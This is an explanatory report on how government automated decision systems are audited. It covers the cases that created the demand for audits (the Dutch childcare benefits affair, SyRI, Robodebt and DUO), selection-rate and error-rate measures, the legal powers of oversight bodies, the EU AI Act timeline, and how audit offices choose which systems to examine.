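# Auditing automated decision systems in government: who checks them, and what the checks miss

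## Automated decision systems and the kinds of audit they receive

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, or that gives a score, flag or recommendation to the official who makes it. Governments use these systems to pay benefits, identify possible fraud, sort visa applications and forecast crime. In an audit, an examiner uses evidence to judge a system against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or an agency's own policy. Without them, the examiner can describe the system but has no basis for passing or failing it.

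Canada has one of the broader official definitions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", whatever technique it uses. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a system that only shows an officer a score, even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive does not cover systems that only automate a calculation or apply a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. In Washington State, WaTech's *Automating Decision-Making System (ADS) Definition Guidance* (2022) similarly excludes software that applies criteria fixed in law.

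That exclusion keeps the list of systems manageable, but it assumes that the software applies the law correctly, which is one of the things an audit should test. The AI Now Institute's *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2022) warns that poor definitions let systems escape scrutiny altogether. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, asks agencies to disclose every type of automated decision-making (ADM), from simple calculators to machine learning. In October 2025, it searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to use ADM and found that only four disclosed in their official publication schemes that they used it in decisions.

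Three cases did much to create the demand for audits. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration stopped and reclaimed the allowances of parents it wrongly treated as fraudsters. In February 2020, The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch instrument for detecting benefit and tax fraud, because the state's use of it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income to claim back welfare payments, a method that a Royal Commission found contrary to social security law.

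The childcare affair also shows that an examination can miss half of a problem. In *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives blamed rigid legislation without a hardship clause, an "all or nothing" approach under which one error could cost a family the whole allowance, and courts that upheld this approach for years. The committee's remit did not cover risk profiles that included nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dealt with those in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), which fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million. Tax offices had used applicants' dual nationality for, among other things, automatic classification in their risk system, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. A test of the risk model alone would likewise have missed the all-or-nothing rule. The number of victims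 is also uncertain. At least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not really victims, according to a newspaper investigation reported in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

### One case from application to appeal

Lena Novak, an invented applicant, asks her city for income support. Her claim passes through seven stages, and an auditor can examine each of them.

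1. Application data. Lena enters her age, address, household and earnings, and the agency adds what the tax and population registers hold about her. An auditor can check whether the data are correct, up to date and lawful to use.
2. Score. The software turns the data into a number from 0 to 100, meant to express the risk of a wrongful claim. Lena gets 64. An auditor can test which traits raise the number and how well it predicts.
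3. Threshold. The agency investigates everyone who scores above 60. The reason may simply be that it has staff for 1,200 investigations a year. An auditor can ask who chose 60, on what grounds, and whom a different threshold would catch.
4. Flag. Lena's payment waits, while an applicant with a score of 59 has the money within a week. An auditor can count whom the software flags and how long they wait.
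5. Caseworker. An investigator sees the flag and asks for bank statements. An auditor can find out what caseworkers believe the score means, and how often they depart from it.
6. Decision. The caseworker finds an unreported payment from Lena's brother and refuses the claim. An auditor can reread the file, compare the decision with the law and check whether the letter gives reasons.
7. Appeal. Lena shows that the payment was a loan, and wins. An auditor can look at how many people appeal, how many succeed, and whether the agency then corrects its records. If Lena's file still reads "fraud found", her case will count as a success for the score in the next evaluation.

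Dutch rent allowance applications are also split between software and officials. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the software pays out automatically when an application meets all the conditions. If it does not, or if the matter is unclear, an official reviews the application, and the applicant may wait longer.

### Fixed rules, simple scores and learned models

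The software in the second stage can take several forms. Fixed rules are instructions that people write, such as to refuse any applicant whose income exceeds a certain amount. A simple statistical score adds up points for a handful of traits. A machine-learned model comes from a program that searches thousands of past cases for combinations of traits that went together with an outcome such as fraud, and the model may be too intricate for its makers to explain.

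Many of the systems governments run are simpler than the learned models that attract most of the worry. In its first audit of government algorithms, in January 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that most were relatively simple and that the ones it audited were not black boxes. Australia's Attorney-General's Department, quoted by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, likewise says that most federal automated decision-making consists of fairly simple rules.

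Simple software is easier to inspect, but it is not necessarily safe. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored students to find those who claimed the grant for living away from home but did not live at the address they had given. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the formula. Vocational education, a young age and a parental home nearby each raised the score, which ran from 0 to 180, and DUO counted students with 60 or more as high risk. Four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands make 160 possible combinations, so anyone with the formula could have written out every score on a few sheets of paper.

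Migration background would not have appeared on those sheets, and the effect became visible only when the auditors compared the scores with population statistics. They sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters by the traits in the formula. In the cluster with the most flags, 50% of students counted as high risk and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the cluster with the fewest, the figures were 3% and 10%. By the time the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation, DUO had scored more than 350,000 students. It had also never evaluated how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

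How much harm a formula does depends on which traits it uses, how many people it scores and what the agency does to those it flags, so even a simple one can be harmful. A Dutch state commission has since advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, rather than just improve the checks on it, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

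### Counting flags and errors

Suppose Lena's agency scored 10,000 people in a year and later learned the truth about every claim, which no real agency does. The people fall into two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful claims | 400 | 200 |
| People flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged, claim wrongful | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged, nothing wrong | 560 | 280 |

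The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags, here 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the reference group's, so with group A as the reference, group B's ratio is 2.0. Because a flag is a burden, a ratio above 1 puts group B at a disadvantage. Where selection is a benefit, such as a job interview, a ratio below 1 is the concern, and a common American rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats anything under 0.8 as a warning. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to fixed cut-offs like this because the figures for small groups vary widely by chance.

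The false positive rate is the share of innocent people the system flagged. In group A, it flagged 560 of the 7,600 people who did nothing wrong, or 7.4%. In group B, it flagged 280 of 1,800, or 15.6%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct. It was 30% in both groups, with 240 of 800 flags correct in group A and 120 of 400 in group B. The base rate is the share of a group whose claims were wrongful, which was 5% in group A and 10% in group B.

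The agency could truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an honest claimant in group B could object that she is twice as likely to be investigated as an honest claimant in the other group. Both statements are true of the same table because the groups' base rates differ.

### What each kind of audit can establish

People use the word "audit" for quite different exercises. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which auditors probe a system's outputs, from a broad one, in which they study how the organisation behind the system governs its work. A slightly finer division is useful for government systems.

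A governance audit examines rules, responsibilities and documents. Auditors use contracts, risk assessments, access logs and interviews to judge whether the agency has control of its system, meaning that it knows what the system does and who is responsible for it. Most of the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2022 findings were of this kind. Three of the nine algorithms it examined met all its basic requirements. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, and the police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. That last finding is serious, but it does not establish whether the forecasts were biased.

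In a technical test, auditors run the model on chosen or stored cases. They can change one trait and see whether the score changes, or compare predictions with known results. The conclusion applies to that version of the model on those data, and does not cover the threshold the agency later picks or how caseworkers interpret the flags.

An outcome audit uses case records to measure how the system treated people. In 2016 journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica did this for COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, without access to the vendor's secret formula. Verma and colleagues recount that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The vendor disputed that this was bias.

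An outcome audit is limited by what the agency recorded. DUO knew the true result for only the 3,179 students its staff had checked by hand, so Holstege and colleagues compared selection rates. These rates support the conclusion that some groups of students were flagged more often, but they cannot show how often the flags were wrong. Equal rates can also mislead. Ferrara points out that a model may raise a group's score for one trait and lower it for another, so that the final rates match even though the model treats the groups differently.

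Auditors who examine the whole process follow cases from the application data to the appeal. They use all the evidence above, along with case files, staff instructions, observation and interviews with the people affected. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, quotes an earlier, narrower definition of an audit, which covers only the outcomes of "a fixed algorithm or defined model". The review's own definition of an algorithmic system also includes human judgement. Only an audit of the whole process can support a conclusion about the decisions themselves, such as that the agency refused Lena's claim unlawfully. It is also the slowest and most expensive kind of audit, and the auditors will usually have to work from a sample of files.

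Many real audits combine different kinds of audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets criteria for audits under New York City's law on hiring software, which requires companies to disclose impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor checks both the choices that went into those ratios and the company's internal controls.

### Impact assessments, validation studies and court cases

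An impact assessment is a forecast, usually written by the agency itself before launch, that identifies who might be harmed and what safeguards to build in. Under the Canadian directive, departments must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes live and update it when the system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists bias testing, expert review and monitoring as separate duties, and reserves the government's right to open proprietary software to auditors. The term is not always used this way. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a scheme in which one type of impact assessment takes place after launch, which makes it similar to an outcome audit. A document's date, evidence and author are therefore a safer guide than its title to what kind of audit it is.

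A validation study is narrower and tests only whether the score predicts what its makers designed it to predict. The score has some validity if claims with high scores turn out to be wrongful more often than claims with low scores, but it may still rest on data that the agency had no right to use.

Courts decide the legal question that the parties bring. In the SyRI case, civil society groups and two private individuals sued the Dutch state, and The Hague District Court assessed whether the legislation complied with the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgment deprived the legislation of binding effect, which no auditor can do. But because the court was reviewing a law, it did not measure how many people SyRI had wrongly singled out.

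### Internal, commissioned and independent auditors

Internal auditors work for the agency that uses the system. They can start before launch, have full access to the system and get faults repaired cheaply. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard these auditors as independent, and organisations rarely share the audit results.

A commissioned auditor is an outside firm, institute or university team that the agency engages. Although the auditors are independent, the agency can use the contract to decide which questions they ask, which data they see and whether anyone else reads the report. Even without a restrictive contract, outsiders may depend on the agency's cooperation. The DUO researchers could estimate the link with migration background only because the agency supplied case data that were not public and asked the national statistics office for figures on students'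 origins.

Independent auditors choose what to audit and decide for themselves whether to publish. The Netherlands Court of Audit used its own risk analysis to choose the nine algorithms it audited, and sent its report to both houses of parliament. Journalists and campaign groups are also independent, but they have no comparable right to an agency's internal information. The usual term, "external auditor", covers hired firms, newspapers and state audit offices, so it doesn't make clear who chose the questions or who could refuse to hand over the data.

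## Who checks government systems, and what each body may demand

How much a body can find out about a government system depends on its legal powers, and few bodies have the full range. An agency may ignore a reporter's questions about its software, but in most countries it cannot lawfully withhold documents about that software from the national audit office. Audit offices can demand almost any document but cannot order an agency to change a system's settings. Data protection authorities can shut a system down, though they mainly examine its use of personal data.

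The table shows what each body can usually demand, though national laws differ considerably. The row on data protection authorities follows the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

| Checker | What starts a check | What it can compel | Must it publish? | Can it stop a system? | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The agency's audit plan or a manager's request | Whatever the agency holds; from the vendor, only what the contract allows | Rarely | No, though managers can | Whether the agency should use the system at all |
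| Audit office | Its own choice, sometimes a request from parliament | Documents, records, data, interviews, and code if the agency has it | Usually, to parliament | No | The merits of policy; individual cases |
| Sector inspectorate | Its work programme or an incident | Records, interviews and site visits within the sector | Usually | Sometimes | Similar software in other sectors |
| Data protection authority | A complaint or its own initiative | Any information it needs, personal data, access to premises and equipment | Not every decision | Yes, by banning the data processing | Harsh or mistaken rules that use data lawfully |
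| Equality body | A complaint or its own inquiry | Varies widely by country | Varies | Rarely by itself; it can often go to court | Errors that hit every group alike |
| Ombudsman | A complaint, often also its own initiative | Case files and explanations | An annual report, and often case reports | No | People who never complain |
| Hired firm | A contract | Whatever the contract grants | Only if the contract or a law says so | No | Whatever the client left out of the contract |
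| Journalists, researchers, campaign groups | A tip, a case or a research question | Only what freedom of information law gives anyone | No | No, though they can sue | Steps that leave no obtainable record |

Internal auditors have full access, but management usually approves their plan and receives their report. American federal agencies have inspectors general, who work inside the agency but also report to Congress and can subpoena documents from contractors.

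*Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) describes audit offices as independent of the bodies they examine and says they report to the legislature. In Spain, France and Morocco they also have a judicial function and can recover misused public money, but this power does not extend to software. Many audit offices, including the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), are barred from judging the merits of policy, as the ANAO's *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making* explains of its own role. An office under that restriction could report that officials applied the Dutch all-or-nothing rule carelessly, but not that parliament should have written a milder one.

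A sector inspectorate knows the work it inspects. The Dutch justice inspectorate, for example, already supervised probation when it examined the scores used there. But an inspectorate has no authority outside its sector, so a fault it finds in a probation score may survive in a welfare score built the same way.

In Europe, data protection authorities have the strongest legal tools. Under the GDPR they can order an agency to hand over information, enter its premises and ban a use of personal data, although each member state decides whether they may also fine public bodies. An agency must write a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing and consult the authority if serious risks remain. These powers concern the handling of data, so an authority can object that an agency had no right to use nationality in a risk score, but it has little basis for challenging a benefit rule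 that is cruel but doesn't break data protection law.

The powers of equality bodies have long varied between countries. Two EU directives of 2024 set minimum standards for these bodies, including powers to inquire into discrimination and to take part in court cases, and gave member states until June 2026 to adopt the standards into national law. Their work is still limited to discrimination, so it does not cover a formula that overcharges everyone with irregular earnings unless those people share a protected characteristic.

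Ombudsmen get their cases from complaints, and people who do not know that software flagged them have no reason to complain about it. Ombudsmen's findings also have an effect only if the government is willing to listen. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the childcare affair, well before it became a political crisis.

Laws rarely specify what a contracted audit firm must examine, though New York City's law on hiring software specifies part of it. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, found no standard requirements for AI audits in the public sector, so the client and the firm generally agree on the criteria themselves.

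Journalists, researchers and campaign groups depend on what the law makes public. ProPublica obtained its COMPAS scores through a public records request to a Florida sheriff's office. If the scores had not been public records, the vendor could have refused to release them, as it did with the formula.

### The European parallel audit of 2026

*Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the largest recent joint effort by audit offices, shows how they use their powers to examine AI. The European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI) published it in March 2026. It presents the results of work by the audit offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland, and covers May 2024 to December 2025. The twelve offices voted on topics, chose nine, and turned them into a common list of more than 92 questions. The topics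 include national strategy, budgets, computing infrastructure, staff and government projects. Israel's office coordinated the work.

The audit measured how well governments had prepared for AI. None of the 92 questions in its appendix requires an auditor to test a system. The two closest are about how many government projects have had a formal risk assessment for ethical concerns and what governments learned from recent evaluations. Both concern checks that somebody else may have made. The joint findings are tallies of such answers and include no measured error rates or selection rates for any deployed system.

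National offices were free to go further in their own reports. Estonia's overview, which EUROSAI reprints, relies mainly on the office's survey of 58 organisations, 48 of which replied. The overview names the kind of software an outcome audit would examine, such as a tool at the Unemployment Insurance Fund that predicts a client's chance of finding work within six months. A survey can show that the tool exists but not whether its predictions are worse for older jobseekers.

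Of the governments that answered, 44% had a mechanism for evaluating the results of AI projects. Yet 78% reported that AI had raised productivity. Some governments must be reporting gains they have no regular way to measure, unless quite different countries answered the two questions.

Governments also judge projects more often by efficiency than by accuracy. When asked which indicators they use, 83% of governments named productivity, workload or efficient use of resources. Only 33% named accuracy or model performance, which includes false positives, and the same share named user satisfaction. An agency that judges a fraud score by hours saved can call it a success even if it sends investigators to the wrong people.

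These percentages cover only the six governments that described their indicators, so 83% means five of them and 33% means two. So few answers cannot support fine comparisons, but they can show that a practice is rare. Only two of nine governments required developers to audit systems for public use for bias before they went live, while six of eight had guidelines on bias, discrimination and privacy. EUROSAI concludes that governments often commit to ethical principles without consistent and testable assurance.

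A preparedness audit is still useful. Auditors need to know where AI systems are before they can test them, and half of the governments had never surveyed which of their sectors use AI.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will give European oversight bodies firmer criteria, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. The Act classifies a system as high-risk if, among other uses, it helps authorities decide who gets essential public benefits, estimate whether someone will reoffend, or examine asylum and visa applications. Software that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from this classification, unless it profiles people.

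The provider, usually the vendor, must manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, and build the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer, here the agency, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The agency must also tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

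Article 27 adds the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before a public body first uses nearly any high-risk system, it must write down:

- how and for what purpose it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints

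The agency sends the result of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and must update the assessment when the facts change. A data protection impact assessment can supply part of the content. The article does not require measured error rates or outside review.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed in July 2026, postponed them by amending Article 113 of the Act. Sections 1 to 3 of the high-risk chapter, which include Articles 26 and 27, now apply to the uses described above from 2 December 2027. One stated reason was the lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management,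 had since appeared.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was put on the market or into service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

If Lena Novak's city starts using its fraud score in June 2027, it can run the same design until August 2030 without a fundamental rights impact assessment. If the vendor significantly redesigns the score in 2028, the duties apply from then. A competing product that first reaches the market in January 2028 must comply immediately.

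A second city that buys the old score in 2029 also appears to get the grace period. According to a recital of the European Union's amending regulation, the grace period depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so it also covers later copies as long as the design stays the same. An auditor who asks only when the agency installed the software could get the legal position wrong.

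A market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documentation and, if that and testing do not settle whether the system conforms, its source code. The amended Article 77 will also change how equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights get information. They will ask the market surveillance authority, which must give them what they need and, where necessary, obtain it from the provider or the agency. If the documents do not settle whether the system breached someone's rights, they can ask that authority to organise a technical test. They keep any power they already have to go straight to an agency, so a data protection authority loses little, but an equality body with weak national powers will depend on how quickly the market surveillance authority acts.

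In December 2026, an auditor can fault a European benefits agency for having no data protection impact assessment where the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, requires one, but not for having no fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including the ban on predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime.

### American federal agencies

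In the United States, the White House budget office issues the instructions that govern federal agencies' use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, defines a use as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Its minimum practices for such uses include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal.

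Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and the memorandum required them to stop using systems that fell short. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, which lets a system keep running without that safeguard. The independent review required in the impact assessment also comes from inside the agency. The memorandum does not bind states, counties or cities, which run much of the country's welfare and most of its policing.

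The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, scrutinizes agencies from outside. Members and committees of Congress request much of its work. It has a statutory right to agency records and can sue an agency that withholds them, but it cannot shut down a system. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that the lists of 15 agencies contained incomplete or inaccurate data. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. In July 2025 it found that the number of AI uses at 11 selected agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110.

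The GAO has also examined individual systems. In February 2024 it reviewed two cybersecurity uses that the Department of Homeland Security had listed as AI, and found that one was not AI. It compared the other, a tool that finds personal information in reports of cyber threats, with 11 practices from its own accountability framework, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. The department had fully carried out four of them. It had not documented where the tool's training data came from or assessed whether they were reliable.

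That is more than a check of policies, though the tool in question makes no decisions about people.

### Canada's peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further than the AI Act or the American memorandum because it specifies who must review a system before launch. Answers to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment place a system at one of four levels, from little to very high impact. A system at level II or III needs review by at least one qualified expert, and a level IV system needs two. The experts may come from a government body, university, non-governmental organisation or contracted firm. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

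Publication gives outsiders material they can dispute, unlike an internal sign-off. The department still chooses the reviewer, who may work elsewhere in the same government, and the review happens too early to show how caseworkers use the score. The Treasury Board wrote the directive and oversees compliance with it, with no separate regulator to enforce it. The directive applies only at the federal level.

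### Australia in 2026

In 2026 Australia was deciding whether to turn its guidance on automated decisions into law. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended a consistent legal framework in 2023, and a new or expanded body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In July 2026 Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the federal government would develop such a framework under the Attorney-General. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which she describes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026) as the country's first mandatory framework for automated decisions in government.

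The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, and would carry out the commission's two recommendations. It also objects that the government has made no commitment to safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the July announcement unless only promises of binding law count as commitments. A private member's bill rarely passes without government support, so the Attorney-General's framework matters more to an agency planning its next system.

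Amendments to the Privacy Act passed in 2024 require agencies, from 10 December 2026, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. Parliament also checks the laws that permit automation. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the federal office that drafts bills, warns departments that Senate committees will ask whether a system may take discretionary decisions, and whether it would apply fixed criteria where the law calls for judgement on each case. The committees ask these questions before any software exists, when changes are easier to make.

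The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) plans to audit automated decisions at Centrelink, the welfare programme run by Services Australia, which succeeded the department that ran Robodebt. ANAO was gathering evidence in 2026 and invited public contributions until 26 July. It proposed to examine whether Services Australia has effective oversight and risk management, whether it is carrying out selected automation projects effectively, and whether the decisions are transparent and subject to suitable quality checks.

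Two of these criteria suggest a governance audit. The criterion on selected projects could lead the auditors to examine case files, depending on which projects they pick and what they count as effective. If they count a project as effective because it clears claims faster, they could give a good rating to a process that underpays people.

The Audit Office of New South Wales examined AI controls at 10 large agencies as part of its yearly financial audits (*Internal controls and governance 2026*, 2026). Only half had a formal AI strategy, and half had not fully incorporated AI risks into their existing governance. Some had not completed the assessments that the state's AI Assurance Framework calls for, particularly for projects older than the framework. The office told agencies to complete all required assessments by 30 June 2027.

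It found that all 10 agencies kept a register of their AI, but four listed only the uses they had assessed under the framework. In those four, a system that escaped assessment would also be missing from the register, so an auditor who sampled from the register would see only systems that had been assessed.

### A system between mandates

The laws above overlap in places, but a system can still fall outside all of them. Suppose Lena's city has a second program that computes no score. Each month it divides a claimant's annual taxed income by twelve and compares the result with the income she declared for that month. If the two differ by more than €50, the program drafts a demand for repayment, and a clerk approves the month's demands in one batch. Lena worked for only four months of the year, so the average is wrong for all twelve.

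The AI Act probably does not apply to the program, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The exclusion is not entirely clear, since the European Union's 2026 amendment lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among AI technologies, but a city lawyer would have a good argument that a program that only does a division and a comparison is neither. Estonia's audit office makes a similar distinction in the overview reprinted by EUROSAI, which classifies software as automation and not AI if it has fixed inputs and outputs and cannot adapt. An AI inventory that used this definition would therefore omit the program, as would any audit that started from that inventory. Even Canada's broader directive might not cover the program, because it excludes software that only automates a calculation.

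The data protection authority could ask whether the tax data are accurate, and they are. It could also invoke the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, but the city would reply that a clerk approves each batch of demands. The equality body would first need evidence that the demands fall more heavily on a protected group. The ombudsman has received no complaints, because most people who get an official demand assume that the city calculated the amount correctly. The internal auditor confirms that a clerk approved every batch, as the procedure requires.

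Each of these bodies did its job and looked for its own kind of fault. The fault here is that the system averages Lena's earnings, while the law requires the amount she earned in each month. Robodebt relied on much the same averaging. An audit office with authority over cities could have found the fault in an ordinary audit of debt recovery, as long as it did not begin by asking whether the software was AI.

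### A specialist regulator or the general audit office

Supporters of a specialist regulator argue that the few AI experts available to the public sector should work for one body. Every government that answered the question in the European parallel audit reported a shortage of AI experts in industry. Brand and colleagues, two of whom work at the data science firm Praelexis, point out that audit offices developed their current standards without AI in mind. A regulator can also watch a system continuously, while an audit office may examine it once in a decade, and it can have the power to order a halt. A critical report to parliament next year is of little use to Lena, whose payment is on hold now.

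The general audit office's mandate covers public money and public services, whatever technique an agency uses, so it can examine a system without first establishing that the system counts as AI. It already has access to records and reports directly to the legislature, and a minister who dislikes its findings cannot easily redirect it. It can also audit the regulator, which matters if the regulator is underfunded or has grown too close to the agencies it supervises.

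The parallel audit is the best evidence against relying on audit offices alone. Twelve offices worked together for a year and a half, and their joint report is about preparedness. That focus may reflect what could be compared across twelve legal systems more than the limits of what the offices can do. The Dutch audit office, for example, had examined nine individual algorithms with its own framework in 2022, though that is a small number for a whole government.

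A regulator is better suited than an audit office to hold the power to stop a system, because an audit office that ordered an agency to change its software would later have to audit its own decision. It is safer to let the audit office choose what to examine, because a regulator whose mandate depends on a definition of AI will miss a program that only does simple arithmetic, such as dividing by twelve. The Robodebt commission avoided this problem by recommending a body to audit automated decisions, covering both their technical side and their effect on people. It left open whether that body should be new or an existing one with wider powers.

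## How audit offices choose and examine a system

An audit office that may examine any system it likes must first find out which systems exist. In 2023 Dutch members of parliament asked the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) what percentage of the central government's algorithms fell short of its criteria. The auditors could not even give an estimate. *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer betreffende overkoepelende / overige vragen* (2023) explains that nobody had a central overview of the algorithms in use, and that the auditors had picked the riskiest ones to examine, so their results did not represent the rest.

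### Counting the systems

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit made a first count of AI systems in government by asking 70 organisations which ones they were using or had used. They reported 433. Of these, 167 were still experiments and 141 were no longer in use, which leaves 125 in regular use, assuming no system was counted in both groups. The police used the most systems, 23, followed by the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits, with 10.

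Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the government's public Algorithm Register. Few people would expect a register to list every abandoned experiment, so that comparison is a little unfair. But even if all 22 were among the 125 systems in regular use, the register would have covered fewer than one in five of those.

The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, it was unclear whether they met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. The organisations classified most of their systems as minimal risk, and the auditors concluded that organisations have an incentive to choose a low category. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk label brings extra duties. An audit office that samples only systems labelled high-risk will therefore tend to examine the agencies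 that classified their systems honestly.

For their May 2025 reports, the Dutch auditors examined three risk models that select people or businesses for extra checks or help, which makes them obvious candidates for publication in the register. Only one of the three was in the register at the time of the audit, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025), a list of questions from the Dutch House of Representatives with the auditors' answers. The tax administration later added a second.

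The Australian Information Commissioner's review, published in January 2026, found that four of 23 agencies (17%) disclosed automated decision-making in their publication schemes. The reviewers could not tell from websites how many of the other 19 automated any decisions, so the figure does not show how many agencies used automated decision-making but failed to disclose it.

The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government's register of algorithmic tools held only 33 records. American inventories are far longer, listing 1,110 uses of AI at just 11 federal agencies. The figures are hard to compare because the British register is for tools that influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly, while American agencies also list AI that only helps their own staff.

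### What counts as an algorithm

The Dutch auditors define an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically when making calculations to solve a problem or answer a question. Almost any program meets this definition, including the one in Lena's city that divides annual income by twelve. Their 2024 count covered only AI systems, a much smaller group.

In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer classes seven of the nine algorithms it audited as technically simple: three decision trees, two systems that exchange data, a search function and a risk model. The two complex ones were image recognition software for passport photos and the police's self-learning crime forecast. Four of the nine could approve applications without an official. All four were simple, so an inventory restricted to learned models would have omitted them.

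A broad definition is hard to apply because no agency can list every spreadsheet formula. Auditors can instead start from an agency's decisions. They list its grants, refusals, inspections and demands for repayment, and ask which software contributed to each.

### Choosing nine algorithms

For the 2022 audit, the Dutch auditors started from the inventory they had made a year earlier. They added systems from a research institute's survey of AI in public services, a report by the National Ombudsman, news coverage, and suggestions from colleagues who audit the ministries every year. The auditors could therefore find systems that agencies had left off their own lists.

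The auditors then applied five criteria. Each algorithm, or the process it belonged to, had to have a large effect on people or businesses. The auditors looked for algorithms they thought agencies were most likely to be using irresponsibly. The selection had to cover different policy areas and types of software. Every algorithm also had to be in use, which excluded pilots and systems that agencies had stopped using.

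The last criterion ruled out some of the auditors' first choices, including the benefits department's risk model, which had used nationality and which the department had shut down in July 2020. It made sense to examine systems that could still do harm, especially as the data protection authority had already investigated this one. But as a general rule, the criterion lets an agency avoid an audit by switching a system off, even if people the system flagged are still repaying money. An audit office that wants to know how a system affected people needs to be able to select retired systems too.

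Selecting systems by risk makes sense when an office can examine only a few, but the results may not represent all systems, so the failure of six of the nine algorithms does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. To estimate a national failure rate, the auditors would need a random sample drawn from a complete list of those algorithms.

### The Dutch framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) developed its assessment framework in 2021, in consultation with government organisations, because the government had no basic requirements for algorithms. The auditors tried the framework out on three algorithms in *Aandacht voor algoritmes*, the report that introduced it.

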